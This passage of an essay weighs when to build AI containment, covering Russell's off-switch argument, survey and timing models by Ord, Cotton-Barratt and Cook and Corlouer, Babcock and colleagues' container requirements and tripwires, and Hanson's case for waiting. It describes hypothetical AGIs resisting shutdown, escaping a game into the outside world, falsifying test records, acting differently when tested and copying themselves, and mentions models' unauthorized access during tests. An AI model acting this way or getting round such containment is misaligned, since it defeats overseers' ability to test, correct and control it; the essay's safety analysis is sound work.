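LeCun's car has brakes because carmakers routinely fit them. Brooks's company made a factory robot, Baxter, that stops and backs away when it bumps into a person, and its engineers added that rule without a theory of superintelligence. Even Russell expected commercial pressure to help. He told Quanta Magazine that people would stop buying domestic robots after only one or two incidents in which a robot cooked the family cat for dinner.

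Fixing faults as they appear works when a fault shows itself early, does limited damage and leaves engineers able to repair it. None of these conditions depends on malice, so Brooks's point that AI has no intentions is less comforting than it sounds. The Roomba can't tell a person from a chair, but it is safe because it is small and weak. In 2012, defective trading software at Knight Capital made millions of unintended trades and lost $440 million in 45 minutes. MIRI cites the case to show that software can do great harm without ill will, and the case also shows how little time engineers may have for repairs.

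Russell doubted that people could make the repair at all if the system was capable enough. A machine pursuing a fixed objective will fail if somebody switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that, whatever the objective is. As he put it in the slides for a talk, *AI: The Story So Far*, it's "hard to fetch the coffee after you're dead". LeCun had argued that AI would have no instinct for self-preservation unless people built one in, but Russell replied that no instinct was necessary.

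That argument applies only to a system that plans toward an objective, knows that it has an off switch and can interfere with the switch. No system at the time met all three conditions. Containment can't easily change the first two, but it can address the third by keeping the switch out of the system's reach. LeCun's brakes are a kind of containment. His argument depends on somebody designing brakes strong enough for the engine before anyone drives the car, which is what the people who wanted to start early were asking for.

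The psychologist Steven Pinker trusted the "culture of safety in advanced societies" to keep AI safe. Russell answered that such a culture consists of people pointing out how things might fail and then preventing those failures, and that it had still produced Chernobyl and Fukushima. It is debatable whether those accidents count for or against Pinker, since the nuclear industry learned from them. It could learn because both disasters, though terrible, left people able to fix the remaining reactors.

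### Etzioni counts the experts

Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI, objected in 2015 that the popular fear of AI "equates intelligence with autonomy", a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (2015). The next year he tried to settle the matter with a survey. The AAAI, a professional society for AI researchers, sent it out anonymously on his behalf in March 2016 to 193 of its fellows, whom it honors for long and significant contributions to the field. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, the fellows were given Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, and were asked only when they thought "we will achieve" it. Eighty of them, or 41 percent, replied.

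| Answer | Share | Fellows |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10 to 25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni called anything more than 25 years away "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and concluded that few experts considered AI a threat to humanity. *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, by the political scientist Allan Dafoe and Russell, objected that the survey had not asked about a threat. Russell had taken part and answered "more than 25 years", so Etzioni's reading counted him as unworried, although he was one of the best-known researchers worried about AI. Dafoe and Russell added that the headline could just as well have been that 75 percent of experts think superintelligence is inevitable. That stretches the data too, because experts can expect something to happen without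 thinking it inevitable.

The survey Bostrom used had asked about consequences. Dafoe and Russell reported that more than half of its respondents gave at least a 15 percent chance that human-level AI would turn out "on balance bad" or "extremely bad". In the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014), Muehlhauser had reported average estimates of 8 percent for an existential catastrophe and 40 percent for "on balance good", the highest of the five categories. The experts were hopeful on the whole, but they gave disaster a higher probability than most people would accept when boarding a plane.

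Etzioni's survey is also a poor guide to when work on containment should start. The answer "more than 25 years" has no upper limit, so it covers both LeCun's few decades and Brooks's centuries. An AI might also need much stronger containers than the existing ones well before it reaches superintelligence, meaning that it outdoes the best humans in practically every field, and Etzioni did not ask about that earlier point.

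Etzioni replied in November 2016 and apologized for quoting an anonymous fellow who had likened Bostrom to Donald Trump. He agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work, but he still argued that data was needed and said "time will tell" on their remaining differences.

As of late 2026, many forecasters expect AI to match the best human experts within a few years, so the centuries that Brooks and Ng had in mind look far too long, and LeCun's few decades probably do too. Even if their timelines were wrong, designing containment early might not have helped, because a container designed in 2015 might not have suited the systems that were later built.

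## 2014 to 2022: models of when protective work should be done

In July 2014 the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, used the term "nearsightedness" for the risk that early work will not suit the eventual problem. The further off a threat is, the harder it is to see what form it will take, how likely it is and how best to tackle it, so an hour of work tends to achieve more if it is done later. Over the next eight years Ord and others tried to work out how much this should count against the reasons for starting early.

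### Ord's five effects

Ord imagined someone who spends ten years making self-improving AI safer. It might turn out that AI was not the greatest danger, that a different part of the AI problem mattered more, that policy would have helped more than research, or that mainstream AI researchers would have done the work anyway. Nobody could blame this person for not foreseeing this, but waiting would have made such bad luck less likely.

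Four other effects favor an early start. Course setting means noticing that a field is heading the wrong way and redirecting it, which is more valuable the sooner it happens. Self-improvement means gaining lasting skills or influence, which is why people usually take a degree at the start of a career. Growth means using work now to get more work later. Ord thought that an hour of early recruiting could well yield a hundred hours of other people's work, though a movement that grows too fast may lose its values or collapse. Serial depth applies when the stages of a project have to follow one another. Extra builders can't start a skyscraper's tenth floor before the ninth, for example. Ord was least sure about this effect, because the examples he knew from business suggested starting only a couple of years ahead.

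Ord thought it "quite plausible" that specific research done immediately had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later, whereas early work on growth or direction could produce ten times as much value. He did not derive either number. Suppose a container took six years to build, the warning sign came two years ahead, and only a tenth of the work done before the warning counted. Engineers would then have to start 40 years before the warning to complete the other four years' worth of work. That is probably too pessimistic, because Ord's discount partly reflects work that somebody else would have done anyway, and that work still counts towards finishing the container.

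Ord wrote about all work on existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster, and did not discuss containment separately. But the effects he described apply very differently to different containment tasks.

Nearsightedness is least a problem for work on hardened software, such as the operating-system core seL4, because this software is useful for any kind of AI. In this respect it is like the general-purpose resources, such as money and political influence, that Ord recommended building up first. The work also has serial depth, because a proof about a container relies on the software and hardware underneath. The main reason for AI researchers not to do this work is that other industries also want secure software and will produce some of it without their help.

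Standards are a form of course setting. If developers agree early on what a container must prevent and which tests it must pass, later engineers will waste less effort on containers that nobody will trust. Standards also take several rounds to draft, try out and adopt, which is another reason to start early. The case for starting early is strongest for standards that specify a result, because one that prescribes a mechanism may be obsolete before highly capable AI exists.

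Ord would mostly postpone work on containers designed for one AI architecture, such as Chalmers's virtual world. Ord did allow for some early research of this kind, for instance to find out whether a risk is credible, to make the subject academically respectable or to help with fundraising. A small team might therefore build a container for an imagined AI mainly to learn which parts are hard, and train some engineers in the process, without expecting anyone to use it.

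### Cotton-Barratt's two models

Ord's timing depended on survey medians of 2040 and 2050 for roughly human-level AI, which left 25 to 35 years. In *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015), his colleague Owen Cotton-Barratt argued that the chance of AI arriving much sooner deserves more attention than its probability alone would justify, because only people working now can prepare for it. Many more people will be able to prepare for AI that arrives later.

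Cotton-Barratt asked in which of two scenarios an extra unit of work, such as a year of a researcher's time, would do more good. In "AI soon", roughly human-level AI arrives within 20 years, so by 2035. In "AI later", it arrives in 20 to 70 years. The model does not compare containment with alignment, and either kind of work could be aimed at either scenario.

The value of the extra unit is the probability of facing the scenario multiplied by the chance that the unit makes the difference between failure and success. To estimate that chance, Cotton-Barratt treated safety as a problem with an unknown threshold. Effort below the threshold achieves nothing, and effort above it solves the problem completely. If people don't know even the order of magnitude of the threshold, they might reasonably think it as likely to lie between 10 and 100 researcher-years as between 100 and 1,000. For a threshold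 somewhere between x and y, the chance of success after z units of effort is then:

chance of success = ln(z/x) / ln(y/x)

Every doubling of effort adds the same amount to this chance. If the threshold lies between 10 and 10,000 researcher-years, going from 100 to 200 adds about 10 percentage points, and so does going from 1,000 to 2,000, which takes ten times as much work. One more researcher-year adds about 1 / (z × ln(y/x)), which is inversely proportional to the total. That is about 0.14 percentage points at a total of 100 and 0.014 at 1,000.

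The total that matters is all the work that people will have done by the time they need the solution, including work that has not yet begun. AI that comes later leaves more time for that work, in a richer world that may be paying more attention, so each unit makes less difference. Cotton-Barratt also multiplied by a relevance factor, to allow for nearsightedness. If the uncertainty about difficulty is equally wide in both scenarios, ln(y/x) cancels out, leaving:

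value(soon) / value(later) = [p(soon) / p(later)] × [n(soon) / n(later)] × [r(later) / r(soon)]

Here p is the probability of the scenario, n is the relevance of work done now, and r is the total effort the problem will eventually receive. The effort ratio is inverted because an extra unit of effort is less valuable when the total is larger.

Cotton-Barratt asked researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford center where Bostrom worked, to estimate the inputs. Their median answers were that early AI was 0.22 times as likely as later AI, that current work was 1.5 times as relevant to early AI, and that the problem of later AI would eventually receive 10 times as much effort. The product is 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3, so by these estimates an extra unit of work does about three times as much good if it prepares for early AI, even though early AI is less likely.

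The eight estimates of the probability ratio ranged from 0.17 to 1.7. There were only five estimates of each of the other ratios, and those for total effort were very far apart. Keeping the other two inputs at their medians, they give these results:

| Effort on late AI as a multiple of effort on early AI | Value of early-AI work relative to late-AI work |
|---|---|
| 1.4 | 0.46 |
| 5 | 1.65 |
| 10 | 3.3 |
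| 20 | 6.6 |
| 30 | 9.9 |

The answer flips when the late problem is expected to receive about 3 times as much effort as the early one. Someone who expects it to receive only 1.4 times as much should prefer to work on late AI, by more than two to one. Changing either of the other inputs alone does not flip the answer. The relevance estimates, which ranged from 0.5 to 3, give results between 1.1 and 6.6, and the lowest probability ratio gives about 2.6.

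The calculation assumes that work done now has no effect on how much work people do later, which Cotton-Barratt thought was wrong. A second model makes the opposite extreme assumption, that effort on each problem grows exponentially from whatever people have already put in, so a 1 percent increase today remains a 1 percent increase forever. Because equal percentage increases in effort add equally to the chance of success, that 1 percent is worth the same whether AI arrives in 2030 or 2080. The comparison then depends only on the probabilities and on the percentage increase that one unit of work represents, which is larger in a smaller field. The median estimate was that late AI had already received 3 times as much work as early AI. The ratio of the value of work on early AI to that of work on late AI is then 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, so work on late AI is about 1.5 times as valuable.

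This answer can flip too. If late AI had received 6.5 times as much past work, which was one of the five estimates, the ratio would be 1.43. The probability ratio also matters more here than in the first model. Someone who thought in 2015 that AI was as likely to arrive by 2035 as in the 50 years after that would have got 15 from the first model and 3 from the second. Both results would have favored preparing for early AI. Forecasts have since shifted toward earlier AI.

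Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to lie between the two models and hesitated to take their results at face value. He tentatively concluded that people should put more effort into early AI, and was more confident that neither scenario should be ignored. He also suspected that, without some correction, people would neglect early AI because they hate to look silly. Even if a 1 percent chance is worth preparing for, the preparation will look like a waste of time in most of the 99 cases out of 100 where the event doesn't happen.

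Cotton-Barratt's argument partly reverses the order of containment work that Ord's effects suggest. He thought that preparing for early AI might mean assuming what kind of AI will arrive, so that at least some cases are solved. Ord's reasoning would leave a container for one architecture until last, but designing it early is a sensible bet if that architecture is the most likely to arrive soon and nobody will have time to design another container.

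The same algebra could compare containment with alignment, but this would require estimates of how much work each will receive and how much of today's work on each will stay relevant, which Cotton-Barratt did not collect. The logarithm would also need to be reconsidered, because he warned that it fails when part of a job is long but predictable, as much of the work on a container is. For example, checking a million lines of code takes a roughly known amount of labor and must be finished before the container is secure.

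### How fast to spend

Seven years later, researchers at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a group that studies dangers from advanced AI, asked when money for AI safety should be spent. *The optimal timing of spending on AI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) assumes that a single funder controls all of this money. Each year the funder can invest it or spend it on research and on influence over the companies that build AI. Research here includes technical knowledge and trained people. For a container, research money would pay for designing it, and influence money would pay for persuading developers to use it.

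The model has around 40 adjustable inputs, including the probability of AGI arriving in each year, the return on investments, how quickly extra spending loses its effect, and how quickly research and influence go out of date. Equations describe how money, research and influence change over time. Research and influence determine how prepared the world is, and the chance of success rises with preparedness along an S-shaped curve. Cook and Corlouer used optimal control theory, a branch of mathematics for finding the best sequence of decisions over time, to search numerically for the schedule that gives the highest chance of success averaged over possible arrival dates.

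They concluded that funders should spend at least 5 percent of their capital a year, and in some cases up to 35 percent, compared with an actual rate of at most 3 percent. The approximate yearly averages for 2022 to 2030 were:

| Difficulty of making AGI go well | AGI median 2030 | AGI median 2040 | AGI median 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5% |

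The harder the problem, the faster money should be spent if AGI is near, and the slower if it is far away. The S-shaped curve probably explains this. A modest sum spent on a very hard problem falls on the flat bottom of the curve and hardly changes the chance of success. With decades to spare, it is better to save until there is enough money to reach the steep part, but saving doesn't help much with only eight years.

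Cotton-Barratt's curve has no flat bottom within the range where success is possible, and the earliest units of work in that range are the most valuable. Which curve is right for containment depends on whether partial containment is useful. It may well be useful against an accident-prone program, since blocking half of the routes to the outside prevents some accidents. But closing nine of ten routes may achieve very little against an AI that searches for a way out.

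Cook and Corlouer's main results assume no warning, but they also tried adding a "fire alarm", when the funder learns for certain that AGI is about to arrive. An alarm six months ahead improved the outcome by 36 percent, but it also raised the best rate of spending before the alarm. Robin Hanson would later draw the opposite conclusion, defending waiting partly on the grounds that warnings will come. Cook and Corlouer had assumed that money would buy little new research in a last-minute rush, and that a larger stock of earlier research would make the rush more productive. Both assumptions seem reasonable for containment, since a team can adapt a tested container in six months but probably can't invent one. The 36 percent figure is not very reliable, because the model's comparison between spending before and after the alarm depends on the units used for money.

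The inputs were mostly guesses by Cook, who reported thinking about each for at least five minutes and "sometimes no more". One of them quantifies nearsightedness. Cook guessed that if AGI did not come until 2050, between 1 and 30 percent of current research on large language models would still be useful, a range that includes Ord's figure of a tenth. The model assumes that research in general loses value much more slowly, at about 3 percent a year. It assumes that influence loses half its value in under three years, so persuading one company to adopt a container long before it needs one may achieve little.

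Another input, the starting capital, was out of date within weeks. Cook counted about $32 billion in the wider movement that funds this work, of which $17 billion was the fortune of Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022. In the model, the best plan saves more when the starting capital is much smaller. At the end of November, Cook published a version that drew nearly all the inputs at random from wide ranges. The best constant spending rate fell to between 4 and 6 percent a year, which was still above what funders were spending.

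The simpler model in *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* points in the same direction but leads to less spending. Donors decide once a decade how much to spend, and they also value whatever money is left after AGI arrives safely. The best spending rate peaks at 3 percent a year if the median date for AGI is 2050, and at 5 percent if it is a decade away. If it is a century away, donors should spend nothing for the first 50 years. In a discussion below the essay, its author replaced money with people and assumed that recruitment and training would expand the workforce by 20 percent a year. With a 2050 median, the best plan was then to do nothing but recruit and train until 2050. This is an extreme case of Ord's growth effect, and it would leave nobody working on a container if AGI came in 2035.

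### Planning for a wide range of dates

In March 2026, twelve years after his first essay on the subject, Ord argued in *Broad Timelines* that people should plan for the whole credible range of AI timelines instead of trying to settle whether they are short or long. He loosely defined transformative AI as AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong and that doubles the rate of scientific progress. His median estimate for its arrival was 2038, and his 80 percent interval ran from 3 to 100 years away.

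In 2014 Ord had used a survey median of 2040, for a somewhat different milestone. The expected date had therefore hardly moved, but the time left had fallen from about 26 years to 12. By his earlier reasoning, it was time to start shifting from general preparation to specific research.

Ord rejected two common reactions to uncertainty about when transformative AI will arrive. One is to pick whichever credible date is most convenient, like a mayor who hears that a nearby volcano has a 20 percent chance of erupting next year and acts as though it won't. The other is to wait until experts agree. Ord thought the uncertainty would probably last until transformative AI was very close, when only the crudest responses would still be possible. He wanted governments and academics to do more to prepare for early AI, though he suspected that AI safety specialists were already focusing on it too much.

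He thought slow projects could be worth doing even though AI might arrive early. A book takes about five years to have an effect, and he gave transformative AI a one-in-five chance of arriving within that time, so a new book keeps about 80 percent of its expected value. In a later interview, summarized in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (80,000 Hours, 2026), he allowed that a five-year project might lose as much as half its value. It would still be the better choice if it would otherwise do ten times as much good as the quick alternative. He recommended that different people prepare for different dates, so that somebody is ready for each one.

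By this estimate, a five-year effort to build a thoroughly verified container looks worthwhile. But there is a one-in-five chance that it would finish too late, and in that case people would also have had the least time to prepare anything else. A sensible portfolio would therefore include a rougher container that engineers could finish within a year, even if most of the money went to the verified one.

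The timing models also tend to treat success as equally valuable whenever AI arrives. But Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) estimates that a future without an AI takeover will be 30 to 50 percent better if AI research becomes fully automated in 2035 rather than 2027, partly because a very early date makes an extreme concentration of power more likely. Preventing a takeover in the 2027 scenario is therefore worth somewhat less. The note still advises experienced researchers who can start at once to concentrate on early dates. It advises funders to aim nearer 2035, because large sums take time to spend well. The correction is small compared with the disagreement among Cotton-Barratt's respondents, whose estimates of the effort ratio alone differed by a factor of 20.

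### When early work does harm

In all of these models, early research is usually wasted at worst. Ord and Cotton-Barratt did mention some ways it could backfire, such as a movement losing credibility when the danger doesn't appear when predicted. But in Cotton-Barratt's formulas and Cook and Corlouer's equations, extra research never lowers the chance of success, whereas early work on a container could.

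Early work on containment could lengthen the lead time by entrenching a bad design. Suppose developers adopt a standard container in 2018 and build their tools, contracts and safety tests around it. If the AI of 2026 needs something different, engineers have to design a new standard and persuade everyone to abandon the old one. This is a stronger reason for delay than nearsightedness about future AI, which only makes early work less valuable, but it applies mainly to designs that many people adopt.

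Engineers may also find it hard to tell that they have the wrong design. Cotton-Barratt's model adds up all the effort on a problem without distinguishing between approaches. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu 2026) models someone who divides effort among several approaches without knowing which are any good or how hard the problem is. Failure may then mean either that the approach was bad or that the problem is hard. A team that has spent ten years failing to secure a container faces the same uncertainty, and might keep working on a hopeless design because it believes it just needs more time. This is a reason to try several designs early, on a small scale.

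False confidence could do more damage than a bad standard. A company with no container it trusts might decide not to run a dangerous system. If it then gets a container with a 5 percent chance of failing, it may run the system, and the early work will have raised the risk of an escape from zero to 5 percent. But if the company would have run the system with no protection, the same container removes most of the risk. Vinge's argument about competition suggests that many companies would do that, and an imperfect container would help them as long as they don't give the system more freedom because they trust the container.

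## 2016 to 2017: the case for building containers decades ahead

Ord's reasoning would have postponed much of the work on containment. Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016) argued in *The AGI Containment Problem* that it would be safer to develop containers now than later, though they accepted that it could be many decades before anyone built an AGI clever enough to be worrying.

Like Russell, they doubted that people could always rely on switching off a capable enough machine. They defined a container's purpose as stopping the AGI from tampering with its environment without authorization and keeping researchers' observations accurate during tests. Earlier proposals, including Yampolskiy's multiple-choice questions, seemed too burdensome for a team with competitors, so the three asked whether less burdensome containers would still reduce the danger.

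### Why a container takes years

Babcock and colleagues argued for starting early mainly because secure software matures slowly. Engineers typically spend years developing and inspecting a program before anyone trusts it with people's safety. For their 2017 guidelines, they searched a public database of security flaws for the main sandboxes and virtual machines (programs that imitate a separate computer inside a real one). People had discovered critical flaws in every major product they checked within the previous two years, and the rate of discovery suggested many more remained. They also cited a saying among security experts that anyone can invent a system they cannot break themselves. Independent experts therefore have to review a container, and its designers need time to respond.

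Standards also change slowly. If researchers find that a container needs other software to be redesigned, not just repaired, they may have to wait for the next generation of that software. Finding this out early gives them a chance to influence its design.

AI developers also need time to fit a container into their own equipment and habits. If the container blocks a tool that a researcher needs, the researcher may disable an essential protection to get the work done. Designers can avoid this by testing prototypes with researchers, but only if they start before the researchers are in a hurry.

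The last reason to start early is that engineers would not have to get everything right the first time. If a dangerous AGI escapes, they may not get a second attempt, so they should make their mistakes while the AI inside the container is still harmless.

Like Russell's asteroid example, these reasons support starting early but don't establish how many years early. To justify starting in 2017, Babcock and colleagues added that AGI might come sooner than expected. They noted that the physicist Ernest Rutherford called nuclear energy "moonshine" in 1933, and that in 1896 Lord Kelvin had no faith in any flight except ballooning. Both men were too pessimistic about technology, but many AI forecasters had been too optimistic. The examples support preparing for a wide range of dates, as Ord later recommended, more than they support expecting AGI soon.

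The security flaws support starting early, but they also suggest that more years of work might not be enough, since the flawed products were already in wide use. Babcock and colleagues admitted that there was no reason to think any of these products would ever withstand a smarter-than-human intelligence. Practicing on harmless AI has a similar limit, because a weak system will not find the flaws that a clever one would. As a partial remedy, the 2016 paper suggests events in which a security researcher takes the AGI's place and tries to get out. These can expose flaws that a skilled human would find, but may miss those that only a more capable AI would.

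### A test that may itself be unsafe

Even someone who expects AGI to be far away has to decide what its developers should do when they first run it. The developers will not know exactly what it can do or what its goals are, and testing is the main way to find out. But an AGI clever enough to discover new security flaws may be able to break out of the test, so, as Babcock and colleagues put it, "the tests that would reveal whether testing is safe are not necessarily safe themselves".

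They thought the first human-level AGI would probably be an experimental system with some bugs. It might even surprise its makers, if they had designed it for a narrower range of tasks and taken only the precautions such a system needs. Its goals could be almost anything, but many different goals would give it similar reasons to interfere with a test. If it knew its developers were testing it, it would probably want to pass, even if it lacked the quality they were testing for. It might want to control the test environment to gain information. If it guessed there was an outside world, it might want to influence that too, for example by copying itself to other computers.

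Containment therefore has to come before anyone knows the AI's goals, as in Chalmers's virtual world. This answers the complaint that it is too early to contain an AI whose goals nobody can specify. Researchers can put off building a container until they have something to test, but they can't sensibly wait until the tests are finished.

*How to Study Unsafe AGI’s safely*, a forum post online by April 2014, already contained much of this argument. It imagines governments in 2040 funding a three-year project to build superhuman AI, which is too short for provably safe methods. The writer expected the first AGIs to resemble the first nuclear reactor, the Chicago Pile, more than the first atomic bomb. They would be a breakthrough, but slow and manageable, and researchers would have several years to study them in sandboxes and learn how to make later ones safe.

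One commenter objected that nobody yet knew how a practical AGI would work. The commenter argued that engineers make most machines safe by leaving things out. For example, a reactor can't explode like a bomb because it lacks the necessary parts. Without a design for an AGI, engineers can't tell what to leave out. This is a more precise version of Ng's objection. It is a strong argument against early work on the AI itself but a weaker one against work on the container, because engineers already know some things to leave out of a container, such as an internet connection.

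### Super Mario

To show how an innocent goal could lead to trouble, Babcock and colleagues imagined an AGI as capable as one of the smartest humans, trained to play *Super Mario Bros.* Its only objective is a high score. It begins by running and jumping like any player, then explores everything else that affects the score, including bugs. The game's designers did not intend the bugs, but to the AGI they are part of how its world works.

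Human players had already exploited bugs in a Mario game that allow a score of about 2.1 billion, the largest number the game can store. The AGI might score even higher by breaking out of the game into the computer running it. By then it would have broken through two barriers and received an enormous reward each time. It might then discover the internet and other copies of the game with low scores. What it did next could be harmless or "quite problematic".

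The story is a case of specification gaming, since the developers wanted good play but rewarded a high score. Nobody gave the AGI a wish to escape. The developers could not have prevented the problem just by choosing a simpler objective, because "get a high score" is about as simple as objectives get.

The story is a thought experiment, and it depends on the AGI being able to understand and attack ordinary computers. A program that can only press buttons in response to pictures would probably stay in the game forever. The story also assumes that the AGI keeps pursuing the displayed score in situations unlike any in its training, but the coin-collecting agent described earlier learned a different goal from the one its reward specified. The story is useful mainly as a warning about test equipment, because the game is part of the container and its makers wrote it to entertain children, without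 considering attacks.

### What a container has to do

The 2016 paper sets six requirements for a container:

1. It blocks every input and output that the developers did not intend, including radio signals and old files left on a disk.
2. It protects the records of a test, so that researchers see what the AGI actually computed and not what the AGI would like them to see.
3. It supports reliable checks, including tripwires, which are automatic monitors that shut the AGI down if it does something suspicious. The AGI must be unable to remove them or study them in detail.
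4. It makes tests repeatable, so that researchers can run one again with the same inputs and get the same result.
5. It allows a secure reset that returns the hardware to its original state after each test.
6. It keeps separate tests from communicating with each other.

Only the first and last of these are mainly about blocking communication. The others mostly let researchers trust what they learn and start again cleanly. This is why Babcock and colleagues thought disconnecting a computer from all networks was not enough. A disconnected AGI could still falsify its test results or leave something in the hardware for the next test.

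No software in 2016 met all six requirements, but Babcock and colleagues believed that engineers could build a suitable container mostly from existing parts. Since any part might contain a flaw, they wanted several layers of protection, with alarms to alert developers if the AGI got through one of them. If a container has three layers, each with a 10 percent chance of failing, and the failures are independent, all three will fail together once in a thousand times. But an AGI that is good enough at finding flaws to defeat one layer is more likely to defeat the next, so the true risk is higher. In their 2017 guidelines, they advised combining different kinds of protection so that one flaw or one skill is less likely to defeat them all.

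### Light, medium and heavy containment

Stronger protection generally costs more, so the authors divided containment into three levels. The table combines the two papers' descriptions.

| Level | Cost to the developer | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Small, like that of using a software library | An accessible off switch, firewalls, ordinary sandboxes |
| Medium | Noticeable, but not enough to put a team out of the race | Constant outside supervision, specialized hardware, stopping the AI from building up information about its researchers |
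| Heavy | Severe loss of speed, convenience or usefulness | Answering only a few yes-or-no questions, computing on encrypted data |

Babcock and colleagues conceded that AI research in 2016 needed only light containment, and that researchers would probably not adopt anything stricter. An AGI that could threaten anyone was still several breakthroughs away. But they thought light measures would probably not be enough for an AGI that had shown it could improve itself.

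This concession brings them closer to Ng and LeCun than their conclusion suggests. They wanted a few people to design stronger containers, but did not yet expect ordinary AI researchers to work inside such containers. They could agree with a skeptic that a program that recognizes cats does not need containment.

Babcock and colleagues expected teams close to human-level AGI to accept medium containment but not heavy containment, which would make them fall behind competitors. Yet they thought a superintelligent AGI would need heavy containment. They therefore treated containment as a temporary measure that lets researchers test an AGI while they teach it human values and make it willing to accept correction, after which it would no longer need a container. The plan works only if researchers finish that task before the AGI becomes too capable for medium containment.

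Early research can narrow the gap by making strong containers more convenient to use. For example, a container that runs quickly but doesn't work with researchers' favorite tools counts as medium, but would become light if somebody fixed the incompatibility. This may be the best argument for starting early, because it holds even if a container is quick to build. Developers under pressure will choose from whatever is already convenient.

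### Do people make most safety decisions early?

*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) makes a more general argument for building in safety early. It points out that the designers of many early internet protocols gave little thought to security, which still causes problems today. Adding a safety feature late costs more and is sometimes infeasible, so developers may release the system without it. The paper also argues that people in a crisis choose among existing ideas, which is a reason to have some ready.

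They supported this with a figure from *System Safety in Aircraft Acquisition*, a 1984 report for the US Department of Defense, which they said estimated that about 75 percent of safety-critical decisions occur early in a system's development. *Integrating Systems Safety into Systems Engineering during Concept Development* (Fleming and Leveson, 2015) cites the same report for a figure of 80 percent. *An Introduction to System Safety* (Leveson, 2013) gives 70 to 90 percent without naming a source. These figures all indicate that early decisions matter a great deal, but they are too loosely sourced to support a precise claim, and a figure from an aircraft report may not apply to AI.

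Leveson's range also uses "early" in a different sense, to mean the stages in which engineers choose a concept, define the requirements and settle the architecture of a particular system. It supports involving safety engineers when a company begins to design an AI, which might be a year or two before release, but gives little support to designing a container in 2016 for an AI that nobody will begin to design until 2035. The internet is a better precedent for that, because its early design decisions still affected users decades later. If AI developers build new systems on old software, today's choices could last as long.

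Leveson's principle may even favor work on goals over containment. She argues that engineers should design out hazards where they can, because the usual practice of adding protective equipment afterward costs more and works less well. A container around an AI with dangerous goals is protective equipment. But engineers can design out that hazard only if they know how to give the AI safe goals, and the case for containment starts from the assumption that they don't.

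Leveson's history of missile safety is more useful to those who want to start early. In the 1950s, each engineer on the Atlas missile was responsible for the reliability of one part, and nobody was specifically responsible for the safety of the whole. Four of the 71 Atlas F missiles blew up in their silos during tests within 18 months of the fleet becoming operational. Leveson writes that commercial aviation and nuclear power changed their designs slowly enough to learn from experience, but missile designs changed too fast. Missile engineers responded by analyzing hazards in advance. AI also changes quickly, so its developers may have to do the same. Their analysis would be limited, though, because Fleming and Leveson note that engineers at the concept stage have limited design information and no specification, and in 2016 AGI had not even reached that stage.

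### Would a container from 2016 fit the AI of 2026?

Babcock and his co-authors knew that the AGI eventually built might differ from the one they were designing for, so, like Ord, they wanted to do the work least likely to become obsolete. In the 2017 guidelines, they called it premature to write a new sandbox from scratch and recommended adapting existing ones. They also put off designing tripwires that would check an AGI's plans for deception, since nobody had yet developed the algorithms that would produce those plans. They preferred tripwires that work with any algorithm, such as one that detects when an AGI has changed its own code.

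Some of their guesses were good. They expected AGI to run on many connected machines with graphics processors, as the leading AI systems of 2026 do, and warned that existing sandboxes suited neither. They also expected an AI to behave differently if it knew it was being tested, which has since become a practical problem. The six requirements remain sensible, but repeatability is harder to achieve for an agent that reads live websites, because the sites may change before researchers can repeat the test.

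The guidelines name Torch7 and Theano as popular machine learning software, but developers have since moved to other packages. Engineers who spent 2017 securing those two would have had to repeat much of the work within a few years.

The most serious mismatch is in what the AI knows. Babcock and colleagues assumed that researchers would control all the information an AGI learned from, and so could keep it away from books on psychology, negotiation and computer security, which might help it manipulate people or attack its container. They recognized that this would be difficult, because an AGI has to learn about people to learn what people value. Neither this plan nor Chalmers's works for language models, because their training text includes a great deal about all three subjects.

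They also described a laboratory in which only a few carefully screened people dealt directly with the AI. Companies instead sell access to their models and connect them to customers' files and programs. The Claude models' unauthorized access during tests showed that a laboratory container would still be useful before release. After release, though, the developer has to protect a product whose customers pay for its connections to the outside world.

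## 2017 to 2022: Robin Hanson's case for waiting, and the speed of growth

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, once shared a blog with Yudkowsky, where they debated how suddenly AI would become powerful. He returned to the subject there in the summer of 2017. Work on AI risk had by then become "something of an industry", and he thought hardly anyone was still examining the main argument for it. He developed his case in a 2019 interview and a 2022 essay. He agreed that people would eventually have to put a fair amount of effort into controlling AI, but he thought nearly all of it should wait until there were real systems to work on.

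Hanson's examples of early work were adding kill switches, requiring an AI to get approval before it acts, and giving it helpful motives. The first two are kinds of containment, so his argument applies to containment as well as alignment.

### Control without knowing the motives

Hanson began with firms, cities and nations, which are more powerful than most individuals and, in his view, smarter. None has destroyed the world. Outsiders mostly rely on law, competition, social norms and politics to restrain organizations, rather than approving their actions in advance or studying their motives in detail. A firm that cheats its customers may face a lawsuit, lose business to a rival and find that other firms avoid it.

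*Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* (Hanson, 2022) applies this reasoning to machines. Hanson expected many competing suppliers to sell AI systems of similar ability. If a taxi firm's scheduling AI stopped sending cars to passengers, the firm would soon notice and replace it. An AI that ran a whole firm or an army might do substantial damage before anyone could cut off its supplies. But human managers and generals also stage coups, and Hanson thought the usual defenses against coups were mostly sufficient. Whoever loses control of an AI bears much of the loss, and so has good reason to prevent it. For cars, planes and power plants, which can hurt bystanders, he thought liability insurance was enough.

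Hanson's analogy supports one part of the case for containment, that people can restrain something without knowing its goals. But it also weakens his case for waiting. Courts and contracts are general tools, far older than the modern corporation, and they have worked tolerably well on organizations their inventors never imagined. A sufficiently general container might likewise work on AI systems its designers never imagined.

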